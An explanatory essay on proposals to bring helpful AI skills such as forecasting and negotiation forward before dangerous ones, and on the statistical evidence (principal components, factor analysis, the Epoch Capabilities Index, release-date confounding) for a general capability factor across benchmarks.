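# General capability factors and the limits of steering which AI skills come first

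## The proposal to bring helpful AI skills forward, and the objection to it

Sequencing is the attempt to influence which AI skills reach a useful or dangerous level first. Its supporters want to speed up coordination skills, such as forecasting and bargaining, which help people foresee risks or reach and keep agreements. They hope these will mature before dangerous skills, such as weapons-relevant biology and cyberattack, which could contribute to mass harm. A government that had a reliable AI forecaster before anyone had an AI weapons designer would have some time to prepare. Critics doubt that developers have this much control. Models that are good at one skill tend to be good at others, so a better forecaster may also be a better weapons designer.

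### Differential technological development

The idea predates today's AI systems. In *Existential risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it "differential technological development". He argued that the world probably cannot prevent a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and that for a few technologies, such as self-replicating nanobots, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over their order, so Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before biological weapons. He counted advances that help attackers and defenders equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries make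 them.

Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the current example of cryptographers racing to deploy encryption that quantum computers cannot break before anyone builds one powerful enough to break today's codes. He also points out that speeding up a protective technology takes only one willing funder, whereas stopping a risky one takes agreement among everyone able to build it. But AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, and Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mix good with bad.

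Deciding which technologies are protective is harder than the examples suggest. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but also lets a country strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom's own paper listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it might help against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way.

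### How developers build and test skills

Developers train large AI models in two stages. In pretraining, the model acquires broad knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text or other data across a large, varied collection. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent and sharpens chosen skills. Much of post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some developers then publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model and train it further.

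A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between a chemistry benchmark and a law benchmark is close to 1 if the models that do best on one nearly always do best on the other, and near 0 if a model's chemistry score doesn't help predict its law score.

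### Applying the idea to AI

The textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities*, from the AI Safety Book, applies this reasoning to AI safety research. It warns that safety work may speed up AI in general, and advises researchers to choose projects that advance safety more than capability. Later proposals apply the same reasoning to the models' own skills.

Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a January 2026 note by the philosopher William MacAskill, lists AI skills that would help governments, companies and the public respond to rapid change. These are forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding trades and treaties that benefit all sides, and fast education for decision-makers. MacAskill would like "narrow superintelligence" in these areas, like that already achieved in chess and Go, before more general or more dangerous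 systems appear. He argues that human thinking will not speed up along with AI, so people will need the help early. He adds that some of these skills are safe to share with a rival, since both sides gain from a system that finds agreements they both prefer.

His note proposes encouraging helpful skills and restricting some large training runs. Governments could give grants and prizes for helpful skills, build the systems themselves, or make advance market commitments, which are promises to pay a set amount for access to AI with specified abilities once somebody has built it. An international project would hold a monopoly on training runs that exceed a set amount of computation and are also meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce something like an engineered pathogen. MacAskill singles out AI research because he expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all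 of it.

MacAskill sketches two ways to write the rule. The law could require a permit for every training run above the computation limit, which companies would get by accepting oversight and agreeing not to work on automating AI research. Or it could require no permit but forbid building a system above the limit that meaningfully improves such automation. MacAskill considers the permit more restrictive and the prohibition riskier. He thinks either could work because only a handful of companies can afford runs of that size, and inspectors could test their models at intervals during training.

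In the summary that accompanies Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), MacAskill writes that he is uncertain whether the approach is technically feasible. The rules would have to cover every sufficiently dangerous skill, and third parties might turn permitted models into prohibited ones by fine-tuning, a short round of additional training. The original developer of an open-weight model can't control whether others fine-tune it.

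Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, leaves restrictions aside and asks how to speed up the useful applications. Besides forecasting and negotiation tools, these include systems that check compliance with treaties, automated research on AI safety, and monitoring for dangerous pathogens. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several methods:

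- Collect specialised training data, and build benchmarks for neglected tasks such as negotiation. A good benchmark gives developers a target and can supply the reward signal for training.
- Improve post-training and scaffolds, meaning the software around a model that turns it into a working system.
- Persuade companies and governments to devote computing power to these applications as AI takes over more research.
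- Remove obstacles to use, for instance with better interfaces or by preparing institutions to adopt a tool as soon as it works.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this may bring the most profitable applications forward by only weeks or a few months, because the market will build those anyway. For applications with weak commercial demand, they suggest many months or even years. No measured case supports these estimates, but the argument does not depend on large gains. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can separate quite different levels of ability, so a small boost could reverse the order in which a protective skill and the matching dangerous skill appear. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they acknowledge that market forces or the next generation of models may overwhelm the effect of the investment, but argue that even a short-lived boost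 can be worth funding if it comes at a critical moment.

*Preparing for Launch*, a policy essay by Fist, Burga and Hwang from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the same claim about order. They argue that AI progress is path-dependent, meaning that early choices affect what people build later. They observe that AI advances along a "jagged frontier", quickly in some fields and slowly in others. It moves fastest where training data is plentiful, a computer can easily check answers, and there are few physical bottlenecks. Policy can change some of these conditions. For example, governments could release scientific datasets that now sit unused on agency hard drives. Fist and colleagues think that targeted changes like this could "flip the ordering" of offensive and defensive abilities.

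Their advice differs by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can deploy new AI abilities about as quickly as attackers can, so faster defence may be enough. In parts of biology, the attacker has the advantage and vaccines or air-cleaning systems take a long time to deploy, so Fist and colleagues would also restrict access to dangerous tools, starting with checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

Fist and colleagues cite the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped deliver a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, as evidence that governments can change the course of a technology. These precedents are encouraging about what money and organisation can do, but they are less relevant to AI, which Fist and colleagues themselves describe as a different kind of technology. Spending on an mRNA vaccine did not make the virus more dangerous, but critics of sequencing suspect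 that spending on an AI forecaster would also improve the model's other skills.

### The objection in four steps

The critics' case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Across AI models, scores in different domains correlate strongly.
2. The correlation reflects one underlying ability.
3. Developers can raise only that underlying ability, and cannot raise one skill much by itself.
4. Helpful and dangerous skills therefore arrive together.

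Each step of the argument can be wrong even if the others are right. Someone might accept that the scores correlate but deny that a single ability explains the correlation, or accept both and still think that a good dataset can improve one skill ahead of the others.

Premise 1, the statistical claim that AI skills are correlated, has support even where one might expect an exception. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose with general capability and training computation, although their designers meant them to track something else. Correlation between skills also lets analysts summarise a model with one number, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. However, the evidence covers only the skills that benchmarks measure well. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt ask for new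 tests of negotiation, and a skill without good tests could depart from the pattern without anyone noticing.

Scores on different skills might rise together because one general ability underlies them all. They would also rise together if each new model received more data and computation of every kind, or if companies worked on every skill at once. In the last case, the correlation would reflect the companies' priorities and could disappear if those priorities changed.

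*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that different AI skills draw on a real common ability. It considers an AI that would only talk, using superhuman persuasion to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI. Such an AI would have to model people in detail and plan around their reactions, and it could use the same abilities on other problems. The supplement compares this to an AI trained to drive red cars very well, which will also drive blue ones. Chess engines stayed narrow, but they also did little to change the world, and the supplement treats the two facts as connected.

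That reasoning is strongest for the extreme case it describes, since a superhuman persuader probably does need broad understanding. It is less clear that a tool for comparing draft treaties, or for combining many forecasts into one, needs so much of it that the same system would be dangerous. Much of the disagreement about sequencing is about how capable a coordination tool has to be before it makes a difference.

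**The lack of separate controls.** Premise 3 is the most practical of the three, and people who build training data disagree about it. The LessWrong post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* considers attempts to make models better at the philosophical reasoning that safety research requires. Its author expects these attempts to also help research on more powerful AI, which likewise depends on reasoning well about messy questions that have no checkable answer. Training on logic problems has improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and the simple prompt "think step by step" led to a generation of reasoning models. Even if a technique improved only one skill, other developers could apply it to the skills they want. The author says that clear examples of a language model improving at one narrow skill alone would count against this view.

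One commenter replies that a person who knows Ainu, a language with few living speakers, could surely make models much better at it, even though debating in Ainu draws on most of the same abilities as debating in English. The commenter also reports, from conversations with researchers at AI companies, that training on one type of task usually does not carry over very far at smaller scales, while pretraining on huge and varied data carries over widely. If that is right, premise 3 describes pretraining much better than it describes post-training. But the Ainu example shows that a model can add a missing piece of knowledge to its general ability, and forecasting may depend more on the general ability itself.

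Some of the proposals do not depend on whether premise 3 is true. A foreign ministry that has already tested an AI negotiation tool, trained its staff and settled the legal questions can start using a better version on the day it appears. This preparation brings the helpful application forward by months without changing what the model can do.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if helpful and dangerous skills become good enough to matter at about the same level of general capability. Correlation between the skills does not show that they will, since two skills can improve together while one reaches a useful level much earlier.

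Dual-use skills raise a separate difficulty because the same skill is both helpful and dangerous. The standard example is finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair a program and attackers break into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI for defence may also speed up offence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes the same point about vulnerability detection but gives forecasting a more clearly protective role, since predicting AI assistance with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons could help people manage it. The order in which skills arrive therefore matters for forecasting, but flaw-finding can't be brought forward for defenders without also being brought forward for attackers, so the advantage goes to whoever gets access first and can act on the results.

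## How a general factor is found in benchmark scores

The objection's first premise, that AI skills correlate across models, rests on a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, *g*, underlies all the scores. Researchers now run the same kind of analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests.

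### From a table of scores to one dimension

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) sets out the usual steps and applies them to 19 models, all scored on the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

1. Standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a hard test on which all models score below 10% counts as much as an easy one.
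2. Correlate every pair of columns. The results form a square table called the correlation matrix, with 1s down the diagonal.
3. Find the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model, keeping the squares of the weights equal to 1 in total. This is the first principal component, and its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
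4. Divide the largest eigenvalue by the number of benchmarks. The eigenvalues always add up to that number, so the result is the first component's share of all the variance in the table.

The largest eigenvalue in Krakauer's data is 4.50 out of 5, which means the first component accounts for 90% of the variance. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on this component, between 0.44 and 0.46, so a model's score on it is almost the same as its average standardised score.

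A simple case shows how the share depends on the correlations. Suppose there are k tests and every pair correlates at r. By symmetry, the first component gives them all equal weight. The plain sum of the k scores has a variance of k + k(k−1)r, because each test contributes its own variance of 1 and each of the k(k−1) ordered pairs contributes r. Scaling the weights as step 3 requires divides this by k, which makes the largest eigenvalue 1 + (k−1)r and its share of the variance

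(1 + (k−1)r) / k.

If every pair of four tests correlates at r = 0.73, the first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.73 = 3.19 and accounts for 3.19 / 4, or about 80%, of the total variance. The other three components account for about 7% each.

The formula also shows why a percentage means little without the number of tests. Even four unrelated tests give a first component of 25%. As the number of tests grows, the share falls towards r. Twelve tests correlated at 0.73 give 75%, while the four tests with the same correlation gave 80%.

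### How many components to keep

Principal component analysis (PCA) returns as many components as there are benchmarks, and most of them are noise. A rule of thumb called the Kaiser criterion keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. In small samples this rule keeps too many components, because unrelated benchmarks correlate somewhat by chance.

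Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, measures how much structure chance would produce. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. A component is kept only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in nearly all the random tables. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, used 500 random tables and set the cut-off at the 95th percentile. It covered 23 tasks and ten models, and only the first component passed, with 95% of the variance. That is a very strong common dimension, but all the tasks belong to one field, so the result is no evidence about how security skills relate to other skills.

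Sample size strongly affects which factors can be detected. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) uses an approximation from random-matrix theory, in which k unrelated tests and n models produce eigenvalues up to about (1 + √(k/n))². This limit is 1.3 for 12 tests and 591 models but 3.9 for 27 tests and 29 models, so in the second case a real but modest skill shared by three tests could be indistinguishable from noise.

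### Components and factors

Writers on AI often use "component" and "factor" interchangeably, but factor analysis is a different method from PCA. PCA summarises all the variance in the table. That includes marking errors and any knack that helps on one benchmark only. Factor analysis assumes that each score has two parts:

standardised score = loading × factor + a part specific to that test.

Two tests correlate only through the shared factor, so their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. In the example where each pair of the four tests correlates at r = 0.73, each loading is √0.73, or about 0.85, and the factor accounts for 73% of the variance. PCA gave 80% for the same table because its first component also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

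In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues applied factor analysis to 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found that a small number of factors captured most of the structure. An advantage of this method is that researchers can find out if a factor model doesn't fit the data. A one-factor model predicts every correlation between benchmarks from one loading per benchmark, and researchers can check how far the real correlations depart from those predictions.

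The choice of method may also affect how well the results carry over to new tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared a PCA-based approach with a model that allows for measurement error and separates a model's size from its capabilities. The second approach predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately, but because it differed in both respects, the comparison does not isolate the effect of allowing for measurement error.

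### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A correlation matrix requires models that have taken the same tests, and most have not. Nobody runs the newest models on every old benchmark that they would ace, and few people go back to run old models on new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, collected 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fills only about a fifth of the table. Their solution, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), borrows from item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

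score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

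| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A program fits the curve by adjusting all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. If some models took both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new test is, so models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version that also gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability.

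The units are arbitrary, because adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

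The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for known errors in the answer keys. It takes each model's best score across settings such as thinking effort and drops models with fewer than four scores. The fit does not use release dates or training computation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

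Putting models on a single scale means assuming that one number describes each model. Two models with the same ECI should then have the same expected score on every benchmark, and a model with a higher ECI should do better on all of them. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false, and that they chose it because it was the simplest one to try. It works fairly well, since the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

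The remaining errors differ by company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

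Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for single fields, which help measure a targeted boost, meaning an improvement in one skill beyond what a model's general capability predicts. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Because the method scales each field to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, it can show that one model is unusually good at mathematics but not that mathematics as a whole is advancing faster than other skills.

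Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, contains almost no security benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a cyber version. This limits the ECI's use for sequencing, because a model's score mostly summarizes skills other than security, and its relation to a dangerous skill has to be measured separately.

### What the early studies found

The first factor analysis of language models found three factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which balances goodness of fit against the number of factors. They interpreted the three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next piece of text). Together these accounted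 for 82% of the variance.

The three-factor model fitted the correlations poorly, as expected with so few language models, although a Bayesian analysis produced nearly the same groups of tasks. Burnell and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). Nobody varied the training experimentally, so other differences between the models could explain these correlations. Still, they are an early sign that a change in post-training can come with a gain in one skill and a loss in another.

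Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took a much larger sample from a public leaderboard. Many of the 3,862 entries were near-copies of one another, so they cut the list to 591 distinct models. They built 12 tests from the benchmark questions, and every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests.

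The model that fitted acceptably in this study had a general factor behind all 12 tests and a second, weaker factor behind the tests of knowledge and reading, although people often cite the study as finding one factor. Parallel analysis did indicate one factor, but a one-factor model fitted badly, and Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in humans. PCA would have given a larger number for the same data, at least 75% by the formula above.

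The tests were also rather similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and three composite tests of factual knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor somewhat. In their tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the common dimensions to make predictions. They applied PCA to the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. The models had only been pretrained. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was close to an average of all the scores. The second gave most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variance.

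Ruan and colleagues then fitted curves linking these components to harder tasks that were not in the table. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. This is better evidence for a common ability than a high percentage of variance explained, because the prediction was about a different kind of task. But overall quality was not enough to make the prediction, which used several components, and programming mattered most for agent performance.

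### What current data show

Correlations remain high on newer benchmarks, which are harder and more varied. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. Rank correlation measures how similarly two tests rank models. When Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test would.

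Even so, a correlation of 0.68 leaves room for specialisation. Squaring it gives 0.46, so more than half of the variation in one ranking is unrelated to the other. Some of that is measurement noise, particularly since some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models. Correlations between individual benchmarks and the ECI range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, which is high partly because the ECI is built from the same benchmarks.

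*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed a larger and more complete table of scores, covering 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported keeping a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. All the loadings were above 0.76, so the factor explains more than half of the variance in each benchmark.

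The same researchers also adapted tests that psychologists use on people and ran them on ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one test, a set of visual pattern puzzles given as images, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With only ten models, a single correlation is weak evidence, but an analysis of ten popular benchmarks would miss this kind of result.

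Other recent tables of benchmark scores may have a second dimension. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a public table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks as "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model capture the main variation in the scores. The paper uses this structure to predict missing scores from a few known ones.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a PCA of benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark. The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the remaining ones looked like noise.

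The second component gave positive weight to tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weight to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o were among the lowest scorers. Because this component is uncorrelated with the first, it describes a model's strengths and weaknesses apart from its general level. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic gave its models this profile on purpose, which is relevant to why skills rise together.

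This result is suggestive, and it matches the errors that Ho and colleagues found in the ECI, but both analyses use essentially the same data. Epoch AI also filled the table's many gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which can strengthen existing patterns.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they included different tests. A factor can appear only if several tests measure it. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of language modelling and found a language-modelling factor. The later studies had no such tests, so they could not have found it. Likewise, a separate bargaining skill can't appear unless the table of scores includes several bargaining tests, however independent that skill may be.

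Broader sets of benchmarks show more variety. Wang measures this with the "effective dimensionality" of a table, which is the square of the number of tests divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one dimension and k if k tests are unrelated. Wang found 1.9 for six benchmarks on a public leaderboard and 7.1 for 31 benchmarks that range from coding to writing. If 31 tests shared just one factor and every pair correlated at one third, the effective dimensionality would also be about 7, because each test's specific variance adds to the total, so the second figure does not mean that there are seven skills.

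Researchers also describe similar patterns in different ways. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlate with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51. Another analyst could explain those correlations by a general factor and treat comprehension, reasoning and language modelling as narrower abilities beneath it, much as Ilić and Gignac did with knowledge and reading. Finding three factors therefore doesn't rule out a general factor, and a report of one factor rarely means there are no others.

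The choice of models may matter most for sequencing. When a table includes both tiny and very large models, differences in overall quality outweigh all others. When Wang kept only the better half of the 458 models on the leaderboard, the effective dimensionality rose from 1.9 to 2.9. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance in four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. With so few models, the drop could be chance, but it is consistent with Wang's result from a larger sample.

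Dangerous skills are likely to appear first in the most capable models, but the large early samples included few of these. The median model in Ilić and Gignac's study had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. Their 66% figure is good evidence that small open models differ mainly in overall quality, but much weaker evidence about how much the leading models of 2026 can differ in individual skills.

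## How much of the factor reflects release date and model size

Most tables of benchmark scores mix models from several years and of very different sizes. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, and larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family. Two unrelated skills will therefore correlate across such a table, just as shoe size and vocabulary correlate across primary school pupils. Older children have bigger feet and know more words, and among children of the same age the correlation mostly disappears. Statisticians call a third variable like age a confounder.

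Release date and model size both have large effects on AI capability. Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford found a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and capability across 757 models (*The Price of Intelligence*, 2026). The first LLaMA family illustrates the effect of size, because Meta released all four sizes on the same day in February 2023. According to Epoch AI, the 7-billion-parameter version has an ECI score of 96, and the 65-billion-parameter version has 110. Fourteen months later, Microsoft's phi-3-medium scored 121 with only 14 billion parameters, so release date matters a great deal even when size doesn't increase.

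Epoch AI warns that the range of models compared affects its own correlations between benchmarks. The models with a METR time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can differ more between tests. Epoch AI's newsletter adds that some benchmarks, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems), correlate highly with the rest even though current models differ on them.

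### A worked example

Suppose that new models improve at each of two skills by 14 points a year, the pace at which the best ECI score has risen since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose also that the skills are otherwise unrelated, so that among models released on the same date, those above average at one skill are no more likely to be above average at the other. Same-date scores on each skill have a standard deviation of 5 points, close to the 4.9 for the ECI scores of the twelve models that Epoch AI lists for July 2026.

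If developers release models evenly over three years, the correlation works out as follows.

1. The trend covers 3 × 14 = 42 points. The variance of a quantity spread evenly over a span is the square of the span divided by 12, so the trend contributes 42² / 12 = 147.
2. Differences between models of the same date add 5² = 25, which gives each skill a total variance of 172.
3. The two skills have only the trend in common, so their covariance is 147.
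4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the total variance, 147 / 172, or about 0.85.

For models released within six months of each other, the trend covers only 7 points and adds 7² / 12 = 4.1 to the variance, so the correlation is 4.1 / 29.1, or about 0.14. The skills are as unrelated as before, and the correlation is lower only because the models were released closer together.

With twelve such skills instead of two, the first principal component would explain 87% of the variance over three years. That is more than most of the real studies found, even though these skills are related only through release date. Faster progress raises the correlation, as a longer period does. At 6 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for models that do not use reasoning, the correlation over three years would be 0.52.

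The example is an extreme case, because real models released on the same date also differ in overall quality. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 with ECI scores of 161, 159 and 156. A more realistic example splits the 5-point spread into a part that affects both skills, with a standard deviation of 4, and a part specific to each skill, with a standard deviation of 3. The total spread is still 5 points, because the variances add (16 + 9 = 25).

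| Releases spread over | Correlation if the skills share only the trend | Correlation if they also share overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 3 years | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Over three years, the two cases look so similar that a modest amount of measurement error would hide the difference, but over six months they are easy to tell apart. A lower correlation over a shorter period does not prove that skills are unrelated. In the table, the correlation falls from 0.95 to 0.69 even when the skills share most of their variation at any given date.

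### Removing the effect of size

Kearns measured the effect of model size on scores, using 4,395 open models and 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. For each part, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. He then correlated the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted scores.

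The average rank correlation between the parts fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell by a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. About three quarters of the average correlation remained, and 0.48 is close to the usual figure for human mental tests. Size explained 52% of the variation on the part it predicted best and 12% on the part it predicted worst. But parameter count leaves out the amount of training data, so a better measure of scale might have removed more of the correlation.

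Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor Ilić and Gignac found is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In his data, an ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests share. His preferred model split this into several factors, the largest of which accounted for 41%.

Unlike the ordinary model, however, the preferred model first transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve and also lets size influence the factors. When Kearns applied the transformation without adjusting for size, the largest factor's share was also 41%. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and the adjustment made almost no further difference. Size also explained slightly less than half of the variation in the dominant factor. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is the better estimate of size's contribution.

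### Removing the effect of release date

Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so studies of recent models have to use release date instead. The most careful of these studies, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), uses a snapshot from 6 July 2026 of a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning or effort setting. Zhu kept 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks, and 96 configurations had scores on all twelve.

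Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. They cover professional tasks, work at a computer's command line, customer service with tools, and banking procedures. The other eight test knowledge, scientific coding, working with long documents, and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

Before looking at the data, Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, one in two parts, with a numerical threshold for each, a practice that prevents a researcher from choosing thresholds to suit the result. The computer's file records show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, which is weaker evidence of the timing than a public registration would be.

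| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of the shared variance | 74.5%, met |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variation, and more than for any other factor | 50.5%, met |
| Removing the date trend weakens the factor | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor after date adjustment | It keeps only one factor, not met |
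| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | The interval for the gain excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Met with linear methods, reversed with tree methods |

To remove the date trend, Zhu fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. If the general factor were only a shared trend, its share of the variance would have collapsed. It fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice as large.

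The result also depends on what counts as a model. With one configuration per model, which left 89 models, the share started at 90.2% and fell by 24.1 points. Among the 58 models with known training computation, removing the date trend lowered the share by 16.5 points, while removing date and computation together lowered it by 9.3. The second adjustment can remove more yet lower the share less because the share is a ratio. If an adjustment also shrinks the smaller factors, the first factor can make up a larger part of what remains. The change in the share is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the factor is due to date.

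### Predicting a hidden benchmark

Zhu's prediction test gives clearer evidence. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time, predicted its scores from the other eleven, and tested the predictions on models not used to fit them. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while release date and model size alone explained 46%. The average could not have done so much better if the benchmarks had only release date in common, so models clearly differ in overall quality beyond what their date and size account for.

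But the other three economic benchmarks were still among the eleven predictors, so the 77% does not show that exam-style tests alone can predict performance on paid work. Zhu says hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a stronger test, but did not run it.

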